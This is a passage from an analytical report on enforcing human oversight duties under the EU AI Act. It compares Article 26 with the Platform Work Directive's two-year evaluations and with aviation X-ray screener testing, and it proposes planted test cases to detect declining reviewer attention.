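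Articles 4 (AI literacy) and 27 (the fundamental rights impact assessment) are not on the list. The 2026 amendment added only the cooperation duties in Article 25. Articles 4 and 27 can still be enforced, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for *any* breach of the Act. These may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures, so one country could fine a bank that skipped its impact assessment, while another might only issue a warning. Each member state also decides how far fines apply to its public bodies, the main group required to make these assessments.

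The AI Office can fine the deployers it supervises up to the Article 99(4) ceiling for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list. A technology company that screened its own applicants with a tool built on its own model could therefore face an EU fine for neglecting AI literacy, while the supermarket chain would be liable only under national law.

When an authority sets a fine, Article 99(7) requires it to consider the breach's gravity and duration, among other things. Duration is difficult to establish when oversight has weakened gradually. The inspector would need to show when reviews became too short to count as proper support, and the deployer may have deleted the records from that period. The AI Office has five years to fine a continuing breach, counted from when the breach ends, so a company would not escape a fine merely because its breach began long ago.

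European Commission guidelines could make breaches easier to establish. When member states lay down penalties, they must take into account the Commission's guidelines under Article 96, including those planned on Article 26. If the guidelines recommended that deployers re-check a sample of decisions each year, a deployer could ignore the advice, but authorities could judge the deployer's practice against it. The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on substantial modification and on when a deployer becomes a provider. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for one new set of guidelines, on how the Act fits with product safety law, but none for those on Article 26. Recital 40 of the amendment states only that support measures should be ready "in due time".

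### What workers and applicants can find out

An authority with few inspectors depends on other people to tell it which deployers to inspect. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The supermarket's applicants would therefore learn that a tool ranks them. But neither notice has to describe how carefully anyone reviews the ranking, so the chain can keep the same wording even as review time falls from ten minutes in 2028 to one minute in 2031.

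The right to an explanation in Article 86 is more promising. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the person affected can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

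Honest answers to rejected applicants could expose a drift in oversight. In 2028 the chain might tell an applicant that the tool ranked her 140th, and that a recruiter then read her application and found too little experience with night shifts. In 2031 it would have to tell an applicant with the same rank that recruiters open only the top twenty applications. She could not know from her own answer that the practice had changed, but a trade union or an equality body that collected answers over several years could see that they no longer included a recruiter's reasons.

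The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on applicants asking for one, and few people rejected for a supermarket job will. The deployer also writes the explanation. It could state that a qualified recruiter reviews all rankings, which might be formally true, and Article 86 does not require it to say how long the review took.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant could be a recruiter who has forty seconds for each application, a rejected applicant or a competitor. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

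Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents under Article 77. Since the 2026 amendment, they make these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the deployer for the documents where necessary. They keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company directly. Article 77 covers only documents created or maintained under the Act. Since Article 26 does not require records of review times or blind re-checks, an equality body may find nothing to request.

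The two exemptions weaken most of these channels. An applicant rejected with the help of a tool from 2027, or of a parser whose output has come to determine who gets an interview, has no right to a notice under Article 26(11) or an explanation under Article 86. If she found out about the tool at all, she would have to rely on data protection law.

### How large a penalty has to be

An outsider with full access to a company's paperwork may still not be able to tell whether its human checks work. Bauer (2026) starts from this problem in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. A person's ability to catch an AI system's mistakes does not show in the output, and it decays fastest when the system is good. Outsiders can see that a company has assigned and trained someone to oversee the system, but Bauer considers this poor evidence that the oversight works. In a trial the paper cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed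 knee ligament injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Bauer's model concerns penalties in contracts, not fines under the AI Act. A firm sells expert work that AI helps to produce, and promises to pay the client a sum *L* if the work fails and the client can prove it. Only a firm that has kept its human skills can afford to promise enough, so a large pledge can signal real oversight. If *v* is the value of the work and *θ* the probability that the client can prove a failure, full compensation requires

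*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*, where *θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*).

Here *θ*₀ is the basic chance of proof, *ξ* measures how far the client's checking tool relies on the same underlying model as the firm's AI, and *κ* is the share of errors the two have in common. If *θ*₀ is 0.8 and *ξκ* is 0.25, *θ* is 0.6. For work worth €100,000, the firm must pledge at least €167,000. The pledge must also be within the firm's means and small enough for a court to enforce.

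The limit on enforcement makes the problem circular. English courts have since 2015 refused to enforce a penalty clause if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer supposes that keeping human oversight alive could count as such an interest, but that courts would recognise it only if large pledges already distinguished careful firms from careless ones. Such pledges work only if courts enforce them. Let *m* be the multiple of the client's loss that the market expects courts to enforce, *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which a pledge of that size would work, and *λ* the extra multiple that courts would allow if they recognised the interest. The courts' practice then gives a new multiple,

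*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λF*(*m*).

A legal position is stable when *D*(*m*) equals *m*. Plain compensation, *m* = 1, is always stable, because no pledge works at that level and courts see nothing to protect. If *λ* is large enough (about 1.95 in Bauer's calibration), there is also a stable permissive position, in which courts enforce large pledges. For England, Bauer puts the dividing line at a multiple of 1.77. Expectations above it rise towards the permissive position, and those below it fall back to compensation. If insurers stop covering AI liability for long enough, firms can no longer back large pledges and the law can fall to compensation, where it tends to stay after cover returns.

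A proof checker has confirmed the core of this mathematics, so the argument is sound if the assumptions hold, but several of them are speculative. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserved human skill as a legitimate interest. The values for courts and markets are calibrated from legal sources and earlier work, not estimated from data, and the model assumes that firms always write the largest penalty a court might accept. The model does not apply where a client can verify the work with certainty. Bauer also discloses running a compliance advisory firm. The results are therefore a weak guide to what English courts will do, and they do not predict how a market surveillance authority will set fines.

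The first step of the model applies more easily to fines, because a penalty deters less when a breach is hard to prove. Suppose the supermarket chain saves €50,000 a year by leaving a recruiter's post vacant, and an authority has a 2% chance each year of discovering and proving the resulting lack of oversight. A company that cared only about money would fill the post only if it expected a fine of more than €2.5 million. If requiring the chain to keep monthly figures on overrides and review times raised that chance to 20%, a fine of just over €250,000 would be enough.

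## Two EU laws that require repeated checks

To prove that oversight has weakened, an authority needs figures from the years when it happened. Article 26 does not require deployers to produce anything at fixed intervals, except for the police forces that must report annually on biometric searches. Two other EU laws set schedules for human checks. The Platform Work Directive requires companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps to evaluate their automated decisions at least every two years. Aviation security rules require people who read X-ray images of baggage to train every six months and requalify every three years.

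### Delivery apps and the two-year evaluation

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines a digital labour platform as a business that organises paid work by individuals through an app or website, at a customer's request, and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed couriers as well as employees, and apply to systems that "take or support" decisions on matters such as recruitment, assignments, pay and the suspension of accounts. The directive therefore covers software that only helps a manager decide, whereas the AI Act exempts some tools that do preparatory work.

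Article 10 requires a platform to:

- evaluate, regularly and at least every two years, how individual automated or automation-supported decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives in this;
- have enough staff to oversee and evaluate those decisions effectively;
- give these staff the necessary competence, training and authority, including the power to override the system;
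- protect them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work;
- take the necessary steps if it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of a worker's rights, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The platform must send information on the evaluation to the workers' representatives and show it to individual workers and the authorities if they ask. Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

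Suppose a delivery company's software proposes 400 suspensions a year for suspected fraud. In the first year, reviewers reject 100 of them, and 30 of the 300 suspended couriers win their appeals. Two years later, reviewers reject only 20, and 110 of the 380 suspended couriers win their appeals. The software made 130 mistakes in each of those years, but the number that reviewers caught fell from 100 to 20. An evaluation that counted successful appeals would reveal this decline even if nobody had measured how carefully the reviewers worked.

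This works because a suspended courier knows about the decision and has a strong reason to contest it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Rejected job applicants seldom know enough about the decision to contest it.

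The directive leaves the evaluation to the company. Workers' representatives are the main safeguard against a superficial evaluation, since couriers know whether anyone answers their appeals and how quickly. But the directive defines these representatives as acting for people who have an employment relationship with the platform, or whom the law treats as having one. A platform whose couriers are all genuinely self-employed may have no such representatives to involve.

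Article 10 also sets no baseline, so a platform could compare each evaluation with the previous one, as NASA's reviewers did with the O-rings, and accept a slightly worse result each time. The two-year interval is also long enough for a large decline. If reviews became 5% shorter each month, they would be about 70% shorter by the first compulsory evaluation.

### Four countries met the deadline

A directive binds member states, which must write it into national law before it creates duties for private companies. The deadline was 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four member states missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.

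Lithuania's parliament adopted the law on 1 December, just before the deadline, by 93 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to its announcement in ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the same day, still counted three countries. The Lithuanian changes take effect only in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

The four countries also differ in ambition. Estonia's economy minister said the country was adopting the directive in minimal form to protect freedom of enterprise (quoted in Tähismaa, 2026, *Valitsus*). The head of the Lithuanian parliament's human rights committee said Lithuania was going slightly beyond the minimum. Italy's government had approved its draft in July, and Pala expected it to take effect on the day of the deadline (2026, *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work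 Directive*).

About ten more states had finished consultations or published work plans, Haász reports, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the European Commission urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's Court of Justice can fine those that do not. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late.

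Even in the four countries that met the deadline, platforms may not have to complete their first evaluation until the end of 2028 or later. The directive is due for review by 2 December 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). By then, many member states may have seen one round of evaluations or none. Article 10 is evidence that EU legislators were willing to impose a recurring duty on private companies, but it is too early to tell whether the duty works.

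### How airports keep testing their screeners

Aviation has much longer experience with repeated checks. Airport screeners decide from X-ray images whether a bag might contain a weapon or explosive. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 sets the rules for their training and certification. Screeners who operate X-ray equipment must pass recertification at least every three years, and most other screening staff at least every five.

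X-ray screeners must keep practising between certifications. They can do at least six hours of image recognition training and testing every six months, in a classroom or on a computer, with an unpredictable selection of images. Alternatively, they can train on the job through threat image projection if they spend at least a third of their working hours on suitable equipment with a library of at least 6,000 threat images. To limit fatigue, someone screening a steady flow of cabin baggage should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes before taking a break of at least ten minutes from them.

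*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) tightened these requirements. Since January 2026, recertification for X-ray screeners has consisted of a theory test or panel interview, a practical test or on-the-job evaluation, and a standardised image interpretation test. A screener who does not pass within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses the right to do the job. Under the amendment, recurrent training should also be spread evenly over each six months where possible, so that airports cannot routinely leave it to the last week.

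The national authority, or a body acting for it, must carry out the theory and image tests. A training institute that runs these tests must be fully independent of the companies that employ screeners and of the instructors who train them. The employer can still evaluate on-the-job performance, even though that part is the closest to screeners' everyday work.

The aviation rules separately require airports to test each piece of equipment routinely, and often enough to find malfunctions or a loss of detection capability reasonably promptly.

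### Fictitious threats in real bags

Threat image projection, or TIP, tests screeners during their normal work. The software holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and their parts. At unpredictable moments, it inserts one of these into the image of a real passenger's bag, or shows an image of an entire fictitious bag. After the screener presses the button to report a threat or lets the bag through, a message shows that the threat was fictitious and whether the screener caught it. The software records each result.

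The airport knows how many threats the software inserted, so it can calculate the share that screeners caught, which cannot be determined from an override rate alone. This is *d* in the override rate formula, the share of errors that overseers catch, and it is the hardest quantity for the supermarket chain to measure. If screeners catch 90 of 100 fictitious threats in one quarter and 70 of 100 in a later one, from an equally difficult set of images, their detection has become worse, and a change in the number of real threats cannot explain the drop.

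Screeners can score well on this test and still be poor at detecting real bombs. If they see the same images repeatedly, they may learn to recognise the images instead of the threats, which is one reason to require a large library. They may also learn to spot small flaws in how the software blends a threat into a bag.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Real bombs in baggage are extremely rare, and experiments have repeatedly found that people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered, baggage-like images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

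The volunteers were not professionals, but a study of doctors found a similar difference. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cases. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The study is also good evidence that planted cases can work outside airports.

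The effect varies by task. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that many misses came from people pressing "no" too quickly, and that participants caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that this option did not restore performance in harder searches resembling baggage screening. Reading a job application differs from both kinds of search, so the percentages should not be applied directly to recruiters.

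They still suggest a problem for anyone who oversees an improving AI system. Suppose a tool's errors fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 cases, and reviewers respond to rarity as Wolfe's volunteers did. The reviewers would miss 16 errors per 1,000 cases at first and 3 later. People would be better off overall because fewer errors would be missed, but the reviewers would catch 70% of errors instead of 84%. If the tool then suddenly got worse, the reviewers would still have the habits they had formed while errors were rare.

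Wolfe and colleagues examined the cause in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). They found that people did not become worse at distinguishing targets from other objects. They became more reluctant to report one. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs is

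sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*),

where *f* is the share of correct outputs that the person overturns by mistake, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A recruiter who catches 75% of the ranking tool's errors and overturns 2% of its correct rankings has a sensitivity of 0.67 + 2.05, or about 2.7. If she later catches 50% of the errors and overturns 0.3% of the correct rankings, it is 0 + 2.75, almost the same. With 80 errors per 1,000 applicants, however, she now misses 40 of them instead of 20.

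This is why one kind of test cannot replace the other. A skills test every three years would detect deskilling, but it might not detect the recruiter's growing reluctance to overrule the tool, because she expects to find errors in an examination and may do as well as she ever did. Planted cases in her ordinary work could detect that reluctance, because she meets them with her everyday expectations.

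### What projection and practice achieve

The 2007 experiments also tested remedies. Several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets failed, but short periods of retraining with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped. People then kept the better habit through long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. This supports regular practice sessions like those airport screeners do on computers.

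Practice also appears to improve detection on the job. In *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners* (2007), Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter used projection data to measure screeners' performance at work. After the training, the screeners detected more of the fictitious threats in passengers' bags, including types that had not appeared in it.

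Projection is better supported as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it. It gives screeners immediate feedback, as the successful retraining did, but threats remain rare. If the software inserts one threat into every 50 bags, screeners see a threat in about 2% of images, and people in the experiments still missed many targets at that rate.

An organisation can also follow its schedule for years and still fail when someone tests the whole checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, although the United States, too, used projection and recurrent training. Some of those failures involved body searches, which X-ray training does not cover, and the tests did not measure how screeners would have performed without that training. Inspectors from outside the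 screening agency found the failures by trying to get through the checkpoints.

### Side by side with Article 26

| Feature | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | X-ray screening rules | AI Act, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Evaluation at least every two years | Training every six months, recertification every three years | None for most deployers |
| What the check examines | The effect of decisions on workers | Screeners' knowledge, skill and detection of threats | The system's operation, on the basis of the instructions for use |
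| Time and staffing | "Sufficient human resources" | A normal limit of 20 minutes of continuous screening | "Necessary support" |
| Protection for overseers who override | Explicit | None in the training and testing rules | None |
| Response to a bad result | Change or stop the system where necessary | The screener loses the right to do the job | Suspend use if the system may present a risk |
| Who outside the company learns the result | Workers' representatives, and authorities on request | The authority, which runs most of the tests or appoints the tester | The authority, if there is a risk or serious incident |

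The directive would add most to Article 26(2) where that paragraph is vague or silent. The directive's requirement for "sufficient human resources" would make staffing itself a legal question, so the supermarket chain could not easily defend leaving one recruiter to do the work of five. Protection from dismissal would reassure a recruiter whose manager dislikes overrides, though she might still have to prove that she was dismissed because of them.

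The two laws also differ in who bears the consequences. A platform must act after a bad evaluation, while an individual screener who fails an image test loses the right to work. Copying only the aviation model would be unfair in many offices. If the supermarket chain gives a recruiter forty seconds per application and she misses most of the planted errors, retraining or replacing her will not help. The test would have to be combined with the directive's staffing rule.

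Neither law lets an organisation lengthen its own interval between checks. Airports have to follow the schedule in the Commission's regulation, which the Commission amends after a committee of member states gives its opinion. Platforms cannot extend the two-year interval in Article 10. This avoids part of what went wrong at Alaska Airlines. A regulator can still loosen a schedule gradually, but it has to do so publicly and for everyone at once.

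### The cost for small deployers

Recurring checks take the same amount of time whether an organisation makes many decisions or few. Twelve hours of image training a year are less than 1% of a full-time screener's working hours. For a shop owner who spends 30 hours a year reviewing a tool's rankings, twelve hours would add 40%. Many high-risk systems will belong to deployers like this shop owner, and EU legislators softened the AI literacy duty in 2026 partly because of the burden on smaller enterprises. Estonia's minimal version of the directive reflects the same concern.

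The objection holds against a single schedule for everyone, but a law can tie the amount of checking to the amount of work, as parts of aviation law already do. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), companies that supply goods to airport shops can qualify as known suppliers, whose deliveries do not need full screening. Where national rules allow, the airport can verify these suppliers by either visiting their sites every three years or checking their deliveries unpredictably, at least once every three months or on 20% of deliveries. A supplier with ten deliveries a year therefore takes far less work to check than one with a thousand.

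Planted cases take little staff time at a larger employer. Suppose the supermarket chain puts 20 applications with known errors into the normal workload every six months. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes three hours and twenty minutes, compared with about 33 hours for a second review of 200 accepted rankings. Recruiters would find about 15 of the 20 if they catch 75% of errors, and about five if they catch 25%. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 13.7 percentage points, so a fall of 50 points is about 3.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Establishing a smaller fall, from 75% to 60%, would take about 75 planted cases in each period. The chain could collect that many over two years, or sooner if it planted more.

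The smallest deployers could not obtain reliable results, because 20 planted applications would make up a large part of the applications they receive. It would be reasonable to exempt deployers that make fewer than a certain number of decisions, or to let providers run the test inside the product and combine the results from many customers. Providers would prepare the planted cases only once, which spreads the cost. But they would also have an incentive to make the cases easy, since a customer whose staff fail may blame the tool. An outside body would therefore need to approve the cases, as aviation authorities approve test procedures.

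### No known right answer

Whether an image contains a fictitious gun is a matter of fact, but whether an applicant would have been a good night-shift supervisor is a matter of judgement, and if the chain rejects her, it never finds out. Similarly, a bank learns whether the borrowers it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. If nobody knows the right answer, a recruiter who fails a test may only be disagreeing with whoever designed it.

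But a test of attention needs only cases with indisputable errors. The chain could take an application with eight years of supervisory experience, enter the experience as zero in the tool's data and let the tool rank it near the bottom. Any recruiter who reads the application will see the discrepancy. A bank could do the same by changing an income of €42,000 to €4,200. These cases show whether reviewers are still reading the applications, though not how well they weigh two similar candidates.

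Testing for discrimination needs a different design. The chain could plant two applications, identical except for the name or age, some weeks apart and compare how the tool and the recruiters treat them. Since both versions deserve the same answer, the chain does not have to know whether the applicant deserves an interview. Recruiters' decisions vary from day to day, so the chain would need many pairs.

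Planted applications can also do harm if they are handled carelessly. A fictitious applicant must not take a real person's place on a shortlist, so the software should reveal the test before the recruiter finalises the decision, much as threat image projection does in baggage screening. The results are also data about employees, and managers may be tempted to use them for discipline. Showing each recruiter their own results privately, and managers only the results for the whole team, would reduce that temptation while keeping most of the data's value for detecting drift.

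Because of these limits, the objection still has some force. Obvious errors may be easier to catch than the ones that matter most, so a high score does not prove that oversight is good. But if the score falls when the errors are just as obvious as before, that is a clear warning, and most deployers currently have no comparable figure.

### Outcomes instead of attention

The evaluation that the directive requires every two years measures how decisions affect workers. If a delivery company's software becomes very accurate, couriers will win few appeals and the evaluation will be favourable, even if reviewers now approve every proposal without reading it. The company would discover this only after an update made the software worse. Copying Article 10 into the AI Act could therefore give deployers a reassuring report every two years while human oversight disappeared.

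One answer is that the affected people care about outcomes. If couriers are rarely suspended wrongly, an inattentive reviewer has done little harm so far. A law that measured only attention could reward a company whose diligent reviewers approve unfair decisions. Outcome evaluations also catch problems that no reviewer could notice in a single case, such as lower pay for one group of couriers.

This is a good reason to keep the evaluation, but the danger remains. The AI Act requires human oversight as a safeguard for cases in which the system fails, and a safeguard that nobody tests until then may not work. Article 10 leaves some room for such tests because it requires platforms to ensure *effective* oversight, which a platform could hardly demonstrate from outcomes alone. Requiring the evaluation to include the results of planted cases from the previous two years would close the gap. Workers'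 representatives would then see how many wrongful suspensions the company had reversed and how many of its planted mistakes the reviewers had caught.
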